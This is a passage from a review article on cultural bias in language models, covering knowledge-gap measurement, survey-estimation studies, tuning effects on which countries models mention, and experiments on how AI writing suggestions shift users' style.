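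If a model loses more points on one kind of question than on the other, the reason may simply be that one set is harder. Zhang and colleagues handled this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$:

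$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Each model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question type and language. Zhang and colleagues assume that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty, so $b$ drops out when they compare a model's abilities in the two languages. They then compute

$$\text{knowledge gap} = \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{local questions, local language}} - \theta_{\text{local questions, English}})}_{\text{knowledge and language skill}} - \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{general, local language}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}})}_{\text{language skill only}}.$$

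A positive result means the local language helps with local questions more than the model's general skill in that language would predict, and a negative result favors English. The next table gives the averages, with languages grouped by how many digital resources they have, from fewest to most.

| Languages | General questions | Local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
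| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

On these figures, if a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time in English, switching to Telugu or Nepali would lower that to 41% for a general question but only to 64% for a local one. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose performance drops less outside English, mostly did better on local questions in the local language even without correction. Chinese-made models had a larger knowledge gap in Chinese than the others did, at 1.44 compared with 0.74.

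Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor results in a local language often reflect weak language skills rather than missing knowledge. But their results could also be an effect of translation. The general questions were written in English and translated into the other languages, while the local questions were written in the local languages and translated into English. If models do better on original text than on translated text, the knowledge gap will be positive even if no cultural knowledge is tied to any language. The original exam papers may also have been in the models' training data. Native speakers rated the translations of the local questions, and the researchers discarded the poor ones, which helps with the translation problem but not with possible training on the exam papers.

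The knowledge gap also compares a model only with itself. A model with little knowledge of Nepal in either language still has a positive gap if it shows slightly more in Nepali than in English. The results do support testing in both languages, because an English-only test can miss knowledge that Nepali speakers would get from the model.

### Estimating what other people think

Knowing that people in Singapore reserve seats with tissue packets is different from knowing how strongly they would object if someone ignored one. Researchers test how well a model portrays such attitudes by asking it to estimate a population's survey answers.

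In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with the answers of 90,802 people. According to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), the models portrayed people in less WEIRD nations as less morally concerned than they really are, and GPT-4o was more accurate about Western nations. Zewail therefore advises social scientists not to try to save money by surveying a model instead of people.

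A second study measured the size of the errors, though for everyday manners rather than moral values. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies judged 150 scenarios. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviors, such as laughing or kissing, in one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and were off by 0.68 to 0.93 points on average.

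The models underestimated the differences between societies. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across the 90 societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

The weak correlation between the models' estimates and the true values largely justifies the small spread of those estimates, though Eriksson and colleagues treat the two as separate failures. A forecaster who knows little about individual societies should keep every estimate near the world average. Squared error is lowest when the spread of the estimates equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation, which here would be about a quarter to a third of the true spread. The models' estimates were already more spread out than that, so telling a model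 to exaggerate cultural differences would make its answers look more realistic but, on average, be less accurate.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper. This fits Daryani and colleagues' good results on the cultural map, which also covers widely discussed topics such as sexual morality. People write far more about how countries differ on sex than about where one may read a newspaper. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a test of finer knowledge because both had used the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

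When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society in the prompt, the models gave answers that closely resembled their own estimates for the United States. These answers were less close to what Americans had actually said, and between 3 and 23 other societies matched them better.

### Why one study finds 0.90 and another 0.27

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) reported a much more positive result with older models. They asked 20 models released between 2020 and 2025 to recall a country's norms on a topic such as divorce or bribery, reason about them, and give a score from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). Across 55 countries and 19 topics from the World Values Survey, the scores of the best model, Claude 3 Opus, correlated with people's answers at 0.90.

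The two studies calculate different correlations. Mohammadi and colleagues pooled all the pairs of country and topic. Most people everywhere condemn wife-beating, and many accept divorce, so a model that gave every country the world average on each topic would get a high pooled correlation without distinguishing between any two countries. Their correlation of 0.90 is therefore mostly evidence that models can identify which acts people condemn. Eriksson and colleagues calculated the correlation across societies separately for each scenario, so a model could not score well by giving every society the same answer.

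Mohammadi and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others, with the weakest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. This gap is in the same direction as Zewail's, but its size is harder to interpret because correlations depend on how much the answers vary. If respondents in a country call nearly everything on the list unjustifiable, errors of the same size will produce a lower correlation than in a country where answers vary more from topic to topic.

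Eriksson and colleagues found evidence of this kind. The models they tested made larger errors for less developed societies, but most, and sometimes all, of that pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how varied and how unusual each society's ratings were. Part of the gap between 0.82 and 0.61 may therefore reflect these features of the survey answers. It makes little difference to people in a society with unusual norms whether a model misjudges them because they are poor or because their norms are unusual.

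### Is this just trivia?

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman argue that these benchmarks treat culture as a fixed list of facts about nations, one that hides differences within a country and goes out of date as customs change. They also argue that the field lacks a theory of what culture is, and that collecting more questions won't supply one.

Chen and colleagues accept only questions with one undisputed answer that will never change. Chiu and colleagues discard any question on which two of the five annotators dissent. Both rules make scoring fair, but they also exclude the questions people within a culture are currently arguing about, such as whether a daughter-in-law should keep her job. A model could therefore score 100% on the remaining questions and still be useless on the disputed ones.

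*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), by Qadri, Diaz and colleagues, proposes that people judge how AI portrays their own cultures. The researchers held workshops in South Asia where participants discussed AI-generated images of their cultures and explained what was right or wrong in them and why it mattered. The researchers want communities to help define the measures, instead of only supplying labels for measures defined by others. The term "thick" comes from "thick description" in anthropology. The study concerned images, but the same procedure would suit a model's advice or stories.

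The argument for fixed questions is that anyone can reuse them. Myung and colleagues used the same questions for every country so that they could compare the results directly. Workshops in Lahore and Dhaka would not produce scores that could be compared this way. Workshops are also slow, while developers release new models every few weeks. Fixed questions make mistakes easier to catch too, as Singh and colleagues could find the flaw in NormAd only because its stories and labels were public and they could rerun the test.

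Each method is weak where the other is strong, so it makes sense to start with the workshop. Community members can say which failures matter and which questions miss the point, and researchers can then turn some of this feedback into test items to run on each new model. Scoring could also preserve more of the disagreement among annotators. BLEnD currently awards the same point for naming any one of the common preschool snacks. Since it already records how many annotators gave each answer, a test could instead reward a model for saying that families differ and naming the common snacks.

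## Where does the bias come from?

Cultural bias could come from pretraining (the training that produces the base model), instruction tuning, principles that some developers write for the model to follow, or the language of the user's prompt. These influences are hard to separate because most developers keep their training data secret, and many release only the finished assistant.

### Letting the model choose a country

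Some developers release their base models, so these can be compared with the finished assistants. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) made that comparison in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, after testing eight finished assistants from 2024 and 2025.

The researchers prepared 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 subjects from table manners to commodity markets, and translated them into 24 languages. Each question required the model to choose a place. For example, a model might have to say what values shape family life in a region of its choice. GPT-4o-mini then listed the countries in each answer. Its lists were correct for about 98% of the 264 answers the researchers checked by hand.

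The models mostly chose countries where the prompt's language is official. Mentions of those countries equaled 78% of the number of prompts for GPT-4o-mini and 43% for Command R, with the other six models in between. The figure was 83% for questions in Assamese and 31% for questions in English. Among the remaining countries, Japan came first in five models and the United States in two, and they tied in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

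That ranking is slightly unfair to the United States, because it leaves out mentions of the United States in the English answers but counts mentions of Japan in them. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan still leads by 10,368 mentions to 8,782, but it leads in only 11 of those languages, and most of its advantage comes from Chinese and Russian. More surprisingly, the models also mentioned Japan more often than the United States in English, by 2,893 times to 2,028.

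### Before and after tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues then asked the English questions of eight pairs of open models, each a base model and its tuned version. A base model only continues text, so they first gave it a few example questions with answers. The table shows the averages for each model.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
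| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Mentions of China | 70 | 97 |
| Questions without a usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Different countries named | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Evenness here is normalized entropy,

$$E = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of countries named and $p_i$ is each country's share of the mentions. Equal shares give 1. If one of four countries gets 70% of the mentions and the others get 10% each, the result is 0.68. Tuned models name more countries but concentrate more heavily on a few. Part of the fall in evenness may simply come from the longer list, since a country that a model names once or twice adds to $N$ but hardly to the sum.

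Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that after tuning, mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, but mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four, including all three Qwen models. These figures support only half of their conclusion that tuning pushes every model family toward Japan and the United States. The Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, shifted toward China as well as Japan. In the smallest, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310.

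The base models also left many more questions unanswered, which lowers their counts. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 before tuning to 26 after, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26. The American lean therefore existed before tuning, which mainly increased mentions of Japan.

OLMo, a family of models from the research institute AI2, allows a finer comparison because its developers also release an intermediate version. They first tune the base model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it further on feedback about its answers. The table shows mentions in the base model, the intermediate version after supervised fine-tuning, and the finished model.

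| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 64 → 130 → 163 | 97 → 520 → 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 61 → 361 → 221 | 216 → 390 → 368 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35 → 395 → 478 | 186 → 212 → 171 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 35 → 453 → 386 | 186 → 213 → 289 |

Most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning. Later training reduces the concentration in some cases and increases it in others, but never restores the base model's spread. The two OLMo-3 models share a base model that gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions, so its counts are too low, but not by enough to explain a rise from 35 to 395. The different prompt format doesn't explain the change either. When the researchers gave finished OLMo models the prompt they had written for the base models, Japan and the United States still stood out.

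Perhaps tuning merely makes a model more decisive, so that it gives its favorite answer more often. A simple model of this is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

With $\beta = 2$, a 60–40 split between two countries becomes 69–31. This sharpening exaggerates the existing order on any one question but can't reverse it. The OLMo-3 base model mentioned the United States five times as often as Japan, but after fine-tuning it mentioned Japan considerably more often. Sharpening acts on each question separately, so it could in principle reorder the totals, but a reversal this large suggests that the model learned something new from the example answers.

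The difference between the two generations of OLMo supports that reading. Fine-tuning made OLMo-2-7B strongly favor the United States and OLMo-3-7B strongly favor Japan. If tuning itself favored one country, the two models should have moved in the same direction. Nobody has explained why the example answers would favor Japan. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine them, although OLMo's tuning data is public and someone could count how often each country appears in it.

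### Is the bias simply Western?

In the examples that models choose, how much has been written about a country seems to matter more than whether it is Western. The models mentioned Japan and the United States most, followed by India, China and France. Egypt was the only African country among the twelve whose counts the researchers listed, so a less Western selection still leaves out most of Africa.

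A model can choose Japan as an example without having Japanese values, though. It can describe a tea ceremony and then advise the user to ignore their parents. Japan's lead also depends on the subject. Japan fell to third and fourth place in politics and history, and the United States led in geography and economics. Models may favor Japan because writers in English often treat it as a model case of a distinctive culture, and treat American habits as just the way people live. In that case, the preference would itself reflect an outsider's view.

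Some evidence of Western bias comes from models' internal activity. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) introduced Culturescope in *Entangled in Representations*. The method copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into another to find what the model associates with a culture. They found both a Western lean and "cultural flattening", in which a model blurs different cultures together. Both effects were smaller for cultures with little training text, probably because the models had learned little about them. The method locates these associations but does not show which training stage produced them.

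### Chinese models and American answers

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* tested whether a developer's home country determines a model's values, which would make Chinese models answer more like Chinese people. It compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4, with those of hundreds or thousands of people in each country. The questions came from two sources: 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity.

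They standardized each set of answers and measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. All the models matched Americans better. On the survey questions, the average advantage for Americans was about 0.32 in the American models and 0.29 in the Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

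The survey questions are better evidence than the moral questionnaire, which separates Chinese and American respondents poorly. Even the average Chinese answer on the questionnaire matched individual Americans slightly better than it matched individual Chinese respondents. The survey comparison's smaller flaw is that it excludes five of the twenty models because they refused some questions.

These results don't rule out the training data as a source of the bias. Chinese developers also train on web text, about half of which is in English, and they use tuning methods that American companies made standard. Some may also train on the output of American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. That would pass on the American models' answers during tuning, but it wouldn't explain where those models got them.

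The bias may come from tuning. On the moral questionnaire, both the models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and avoiding harm, which the Chinese respondents rated only about average. Developers everywhere tune assistants to be "harmless", which could make their models resemble Americans without anyone intending it. The researchers say they can only speculate about causes.

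Other studies do find that Chinese models differ from American ones. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models on Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, prompting each in its developer's language. Qwen matched China closely on every dimension, but DeepSeek was about as unwilling to accept unequal power as the American models and was the most indulgent of all the models. The study concludes that the two Chinese models together reflect Chinese values, but their average is weak evidence for this because they differ so much. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek gave power and achievement less importance than ChatGPT and Gemini did, but that doesn't show that its values are closer to those of people in China.

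There is stronger evidence that a developer's location affects a model's knowledge. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chinese models generally beat American ones, including GPT-5.1, on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry. This result and Qwen's greater tendency to mention China suggest that a developer's location affects what a model knows and talks about more than which values it expresses.

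### Does writing in another language help?

The language of the prompt strongly affects which country a model talks about, but values follow it much less closely.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. They tested three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's GPT models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. In each prompt, they asked the model to imagine the replies of ten random people on a topic such as abortion. This let them compare the share of imagined replies in favor with the share in a real population.

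Danish and Dutch are good test languages because each is spoken mainly in one country. A prompt in Danish should bring out Danish values if pretraining text determines a model's values, and American values if tuning in English does. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese, so neither explanation fits all three languages.

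Better language skills did not reliably bring models closer to local values. Gemma models with higher scores on language tests were closer to local values in all four languages. For OpenAI's models this held only in English, and in Dutch the higher-scoring models were further from local values. Rystrøm and colleagues added OLMo in a later version of the study and found that its results were inconsistent as well. The first version tested three models per family, which makes the effect of language skill hard to separate from other differences between models. How consistently a model answered the same question predicted its closeness to local values better than its language skill did.

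In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also measured how much more naming a culture helps than switching the language does. For each survey question, they correlated the models' answers for 11 countries with people's average answers there. The table gives the results for the World Values Survey questions.

| Prompt | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| In the country's language, answering as "a human" | 0.23 |
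| In the country's language, answering as a person from there | 0.38 |
| In English, answering as a person from there | 0.44 |

English may have come out ahead because models learn much of what they know about national values from descriptions in English.

Even the best of these prompts did not remove the default. Across all the questions, the models' answers to prompts in Chinese correlated at 0.38 with those of people in China and 0.81 with those of people in Germany. When the models were told in English to answer as a Chinese person, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.75.

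Language does carry some cultural information on a few topics. On average, the models rated religion as far more important when answering in Arabic than in Chinese, just as people in Egypt rate it higher than people in China do. DeepSeek, however, rated it less important in Arabic. Naming the culture sometimes produced a caricature. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that country cues worked best for places that differ from English-speaking countries in several obvious ways, such as India and China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the cues changed the answers considerably but often did little to improve them.

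*Clash of Languages* (2026) found something similar in politics. The position a model treats as neutral shifts with the prompt's language, but the study detected no link between those shifts and the values of the language's speakers. It covered only 16 languages, so it could easily have missed a modest link.

### Can a constitution fix its authors' values in a model?

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written constitution. In the original version of this method, the model criticizes and revises its own answers according to stated principles, such as choosing the least discriminatory response. Pourdavood (2026) argues in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that this can lock in the culture of the people who wrote the principles.

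In one study, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree strongly. Its answers were most like those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked fourteenth. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages. Without the instruction that introduced the survey, Claude refused more often, but its answers were nearly identical on the questions it answered both times.

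Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. Adding a line such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" did not change the position behind the advice in three-quarters of cases. When the position did change, it moved toward the named country's values 60% of the time. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of its answers on gender and family, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

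The claim that Claude is more extreme than any nation rests on comparing one respondent with national averages, so it is less striking than it sounds. Suppose 85% of a country's people rate homosexuality 10 out of 10 and the rest rate it 1. The country's average would be 8.65, and the highest national average in the survey was 9.02. By the same test, everyone in that 85% would count as "beyond" all 90 countries. Claude's answers are at the progressive end of the scale, as are many people's.

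The study also can't show that the constitution is responsible. It tested only Claude models, so it has no comparison with a model trained without a constitution. Chinese and American models from many other companies lean in the same direction, so Claude's constitution can't have caused the general pattern. Removing the survey instruction leaves the effects of training in place. Pourdavood acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the constitution from the effects of the pretraining data or human ratings.

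A better test would change the principles and keep everything else the same. Anthropic came close in an earlier experiment, which Pourdavood describes. About 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution online, and the resulting model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the company's own version. Written principles can therefore change a model's behavior. But both constitutions came from the United States, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people in other countries would produce a model with different values. Claude's firmness on gender equality fits principles that explicitly favor equality, though ratings from people who share that view could have the same effect.

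The question has become more important since then. Both models that Pourdavood tested predate Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a longer document that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude also uses the document to generate training data, which gives its authors another way to influence the model. *Living constitutions* (2026), which sketches a constitution for a Danish model, objects that the new version is less modular, so another country adapting it would have to accept most groups of values as a whole or revise the text heavily.

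### How much does each explanation account for?

No study can divide the bias into percentages, and the answer depends on which kind of bias one means.

The prompt's language has the largest effect on which examples a model chooses, and supervised fine-tuning explains most of the further narrowing, at least in English. Bias is already clear in base models, since the United States was the most mentioned country in six of the eight that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested. They are therefore wrong to place the first clear signs of bias after pretraining. Pretraining also seems to limit how many countries a model names. Across the 24 languages, the assistants named more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a web archive often used for pretraining (rank correlation 0.84). English makes up 45% of the archive and Amharic 0.003%, and the models named an average of 157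 countries in English but only 38 in Amharic. Some of this difference is natural, since people speak Amharic mainly in Ethiopia and a question in Amharic is more likely to be about that country.

The causes of bias in values are less certain. The developer's nationality and the language of the prompt each explain little. That leaves the pretraining text and the tuning methods that developers share. These studies can't separate the two, because none of them gave the same values survey to a model before and after tuning. Changing the language of the pretraining text is unlikely to be enough to remove the bias, as even models trained only on Arabic did badly on the CAMeL test of Arab and Western items. AceGPT, which had extra Arabic training, might have helped to settle the question, but it refused too many questions in the survey. A constitution may strengthen particular commitments in Claude,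 but it can't explain a bias that also appears in models without one.

A developer who wants a model to draw on more of the world should probably start with the example answers. They are far fewer than the pages of pretraining text, and in OLMo they made Japan up to thirteen times as prominent.

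## Do biased suggestions change what people write?

A biased suggestion has no effect if the user ignores it. People can disregard advice like the individualist advice in Jeripity Venkata's audit, and they can rewrite or discard a stilted email draft. Researchers therefore have to run experiments with people to find out how much of a model's bias reaches users' own writing.

A rough formula shows what such experiments can detect. Suppose a number can describe some feature of style, such as formality. Write $u$ for the writer's usual level, $m$ for the model's, and $r$ for the share of the final text that comes from the model. The level of the final text is then about

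$$(1-r)\,u + r\,m,$$

so the model shifts the writer by $r(m-u)$. The shift is zero if the writer takes nothing from the model, or if the model already writes as they do.

### Essays on food, festivals and famous people

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants each wrote four English texts of at least 50 words. Three were about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans got suggestions from GPT-4o while they typed. The suggestions appeared in gray and were up to ten words long, and participants could press Tab to accept them.

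| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Share of suggestions accepted in an average task | 25% | 19% |
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

The suggestions saved Indians 35% of their time and Americans about 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that Americans gained more efficiency depends on a different measure, productivity per suggestion, which divides a person's whole writing speed, rather than the speed they gained, by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 20 words a minute, one who accepts two suggestions scores 10 and one who accepts five scores 4, even if the suggestions saved neither of them any time. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score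 lower regardless of how much the suggestions helped them.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. Each percentage has a standard error of more than four points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence for unequal benefits is weak, though there is better evidence about style.

### Toward American writing, or just toward the model?

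To measure how alike two essays were, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (3,072 here) so that texts with similar meaning and wording get similar lists. The similarity of essays $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Comparing every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic gave an average of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. That is a moderate rise, of 0.44 standard deviations. The significance test treats thousands of pairs as independent although they come from 118 people, so it overstates the certainty.

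A rise in similarity doesn't by itself mean that anyone became more Western. Suppose the average Indian style is at 0, the average American style is at 10, and the model writes half of every text. If the model's own style is at 8, the Indians end up at 4 and the Americans at 9. If it is at 5, they end up at 2.5 and 7.5. The gap shrinks from 10 to 5 in both cases, and it would shrink by the same amount whatever the model's style, because both groups borrow from the same source. The essays also became more alike within each country, by about the same amount in both, as we would expect if the suggestions made everyone's writing more alike.

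Agarwal and colleagues compared essays by Indians who had AI with essays by Americans who didn't, and essays by Americans who had AI with essays by Indians who didn't. In the example with the model at 8, the assisted Indians are 6 away from the unassisted Americans, while the assisted Americans are 9 away from the unassisted Indians. With the model at 5, both distances would be 7.5. In the experiment, AI brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. One would expect this pattern from a model that writes more like an American.

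Part of the asymmetry could arise because Indians took more of their text from the model than Americans did (53% against 42%). Under the simple formula, a model midway between the two groups would shift the Indians 1.3 times as far as the Americans. The observed ratio is about 1.8, so heavier use probably doesn't explain all of the asymmetry. But both effects are small, and the researchers did not test whether they differ by more than chance.

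Their other tests mostly support convergence but don't establish its direction. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the embeddings whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without AI to 83.5% with it. On the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, where always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The emails mentioned no dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's nationality, so the change must involve wording or tone. Correcting second-language grammar can't fully explain it, since a grammar checker found that errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

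One result shows which group moved toward the other. Without AI, a smaller share of the words Indians wrote were distinct than of the words Americans wrote. With AI, the Indians' share rose to the American level, while the Americans' share did not change.

### What people kept and what they lost

The Indian participants mostly resisted the suggested topics. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, the first festival was always Christmas, and the first celebrity was almost always Western. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity suggested. Christmas was the favorite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians writing without AI and 5 of the 36 writing with it, nearly the same rate. Sushi appeared in three essays written with AI and in none written without it. Indian public figures made up 54% of choices without AI and 44% with it, a difference that could easily be due to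 chance in groups this small.

The suggestions had a larger effect on the details people included. One participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", filled with "happiness and warmth". An unassisted essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg, raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues describe this as seeing Indian culture through Western eyes.

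That may be right, but they looked for such changes only in the Indian essays. An American's account of Thanksgiving might lose a grandmother's recipe in the same way. A model given only the first few words of an essay has no information about what the writer's family does, so it offers phrases that suit almost any family. Those phrases count toward the 50-word minimum just as specific details like nutmeg do. The reader loses detail in either case, but calling the loss Westernization would require evidence that Indian essays lose more than American ones.

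### A full draft in one's own language

Those participants wrote in English, which was not a first language for most of the Indians. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda et al., 2026) tested 86 Japanese and 89 American employees in their own languages. Each wrote three emails to a boss, asking for a favor, disagreeing, or refusing a task. They wrote the first without help. For the other two, a button produced a complete draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. In a request for leave to attend a wedding, the direct draft described missing it as "truly not an option for me", while the indirect draft apologized for "this selfish request".

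The researchers counted apologies, hedges, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Unaided, the Japanese used more of them than the Americans. The drafts then changed the counts as follows:

| | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups therefore moved most when the draft clashed with their own habits, and an un-American draft moved Americans at least as much as a direct one moved the Japanese. Sakai and colleagues correctly conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive, but this follows almost automatically from how much people copied. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. With $r$ that high, the shift $r(m-u)$ is nearly the whole distance between the draft and the writer, so a more distant draft must produce a larger shift.

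In their statistical model, the change under AI was 0.93 lower for each additional marker in a person's unaided email, so the final email kept only about 0.07 of that marker. A person who normally used ten more markers per 100 words than a colleague would be expected to use only 0.7 more after editing the same draft. Some of this narrowing would have happened without AI, because the three emails dealt with different situations and a single email is a noisy sample of anyone's style.

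The experiment doesn't show how often people get a draft that clashes with their culture. The researchers had three current models write candidate drafts, picked the pairs that differed most, and translated them so that both groups saw the same ones. The models adapted somewhat to the language of the prompt, averaging 10.5 markers per 100 words in response to Japanese prompts and 7.8 in response to English ones. A Japanese employee using one of these models in Japanese would probably get something more suitable than the direct drafts in the study.

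Only 64% of the 139 Americans who completed the study properly asked for a draft both times, compared with 97% of the Japanese. One American who wrote unaided said it felt "more genuine". The analysis excluded anyone who didn't ask both times, so the results describe people who use the drafts, and the average effect on all American employees would be smaller.

### Does it help to know the model's values?

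In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the autocomplete setup with 149 Indians and Americans. Some first saw a chart of "the AI's values", taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions. Among people who saw no chart, suggestions supplied 51% of the Indians' text and 22% of the Americans', a wider gap in reliance than Agarwal and colleagues found.

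People who saw the chart first took 24% of their text from the model, compared with 36% for those who saw no chart. Their essays were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.46 instead of 0.53. The other two groups answered the values questions before seeing a chart. The share of text they took from the model did not fall by a statistically clear amount, and their essays were more alike than the no-chart group's (0.58 and 0.60). A warning can apparently make people write more of their own text, but this one worked in only one of its three versions. Everyone in the study had suggestions, so the study can't show whether the chart reduced any shift toward Western style.

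### When the user and the model share a culture

If a culturally mismatched model pulls people away from their own style, a matched one might help them work better. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI models as cultural beings*, with three studies of ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

In the first study, versions 3.5 and 4 of both chatbots answered multiple-choice questions from established psychological scales. The American and Chinese models largely reflected the norms, values and thinking styles of their own countries. In the second, an experiment, people solved creative problems with a chatbot. When the person and the chatbot had the same cultural background, the solutions were more useful but no more novel, and only for local tasks, not global ones. The researchers attribute the gain to flow, a state of absorption in one's work. The third study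 used paired reports from supervisors and subordinates in workplaces and found the same pattern.

The first study's results conflict with those of *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, which found that newer Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The models and questionnaires differ, so both results could be correct. But if a Chinese chatbot doesn't reliably reflect Chinese values, shared values may not explain why the matched pairs were more useful. Local knowledge would explain the pattern at least as well. A chatbot with information about how people in a city shop or commute should make a local plan more useful but not more original, and should be no better on a global task. Users may also become absorbed more easily when they don't have to correct the chatbot's facts.

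Scoring creative work may also introduce error. *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* found that Chinese and Western judges both rated stories from their own culture as more appropriate. Appropriateness is close to usefulness, so a judge who shares the user's background might favor the matched pair's solution because it feels familiar.

### Looking for the effect outside experiments

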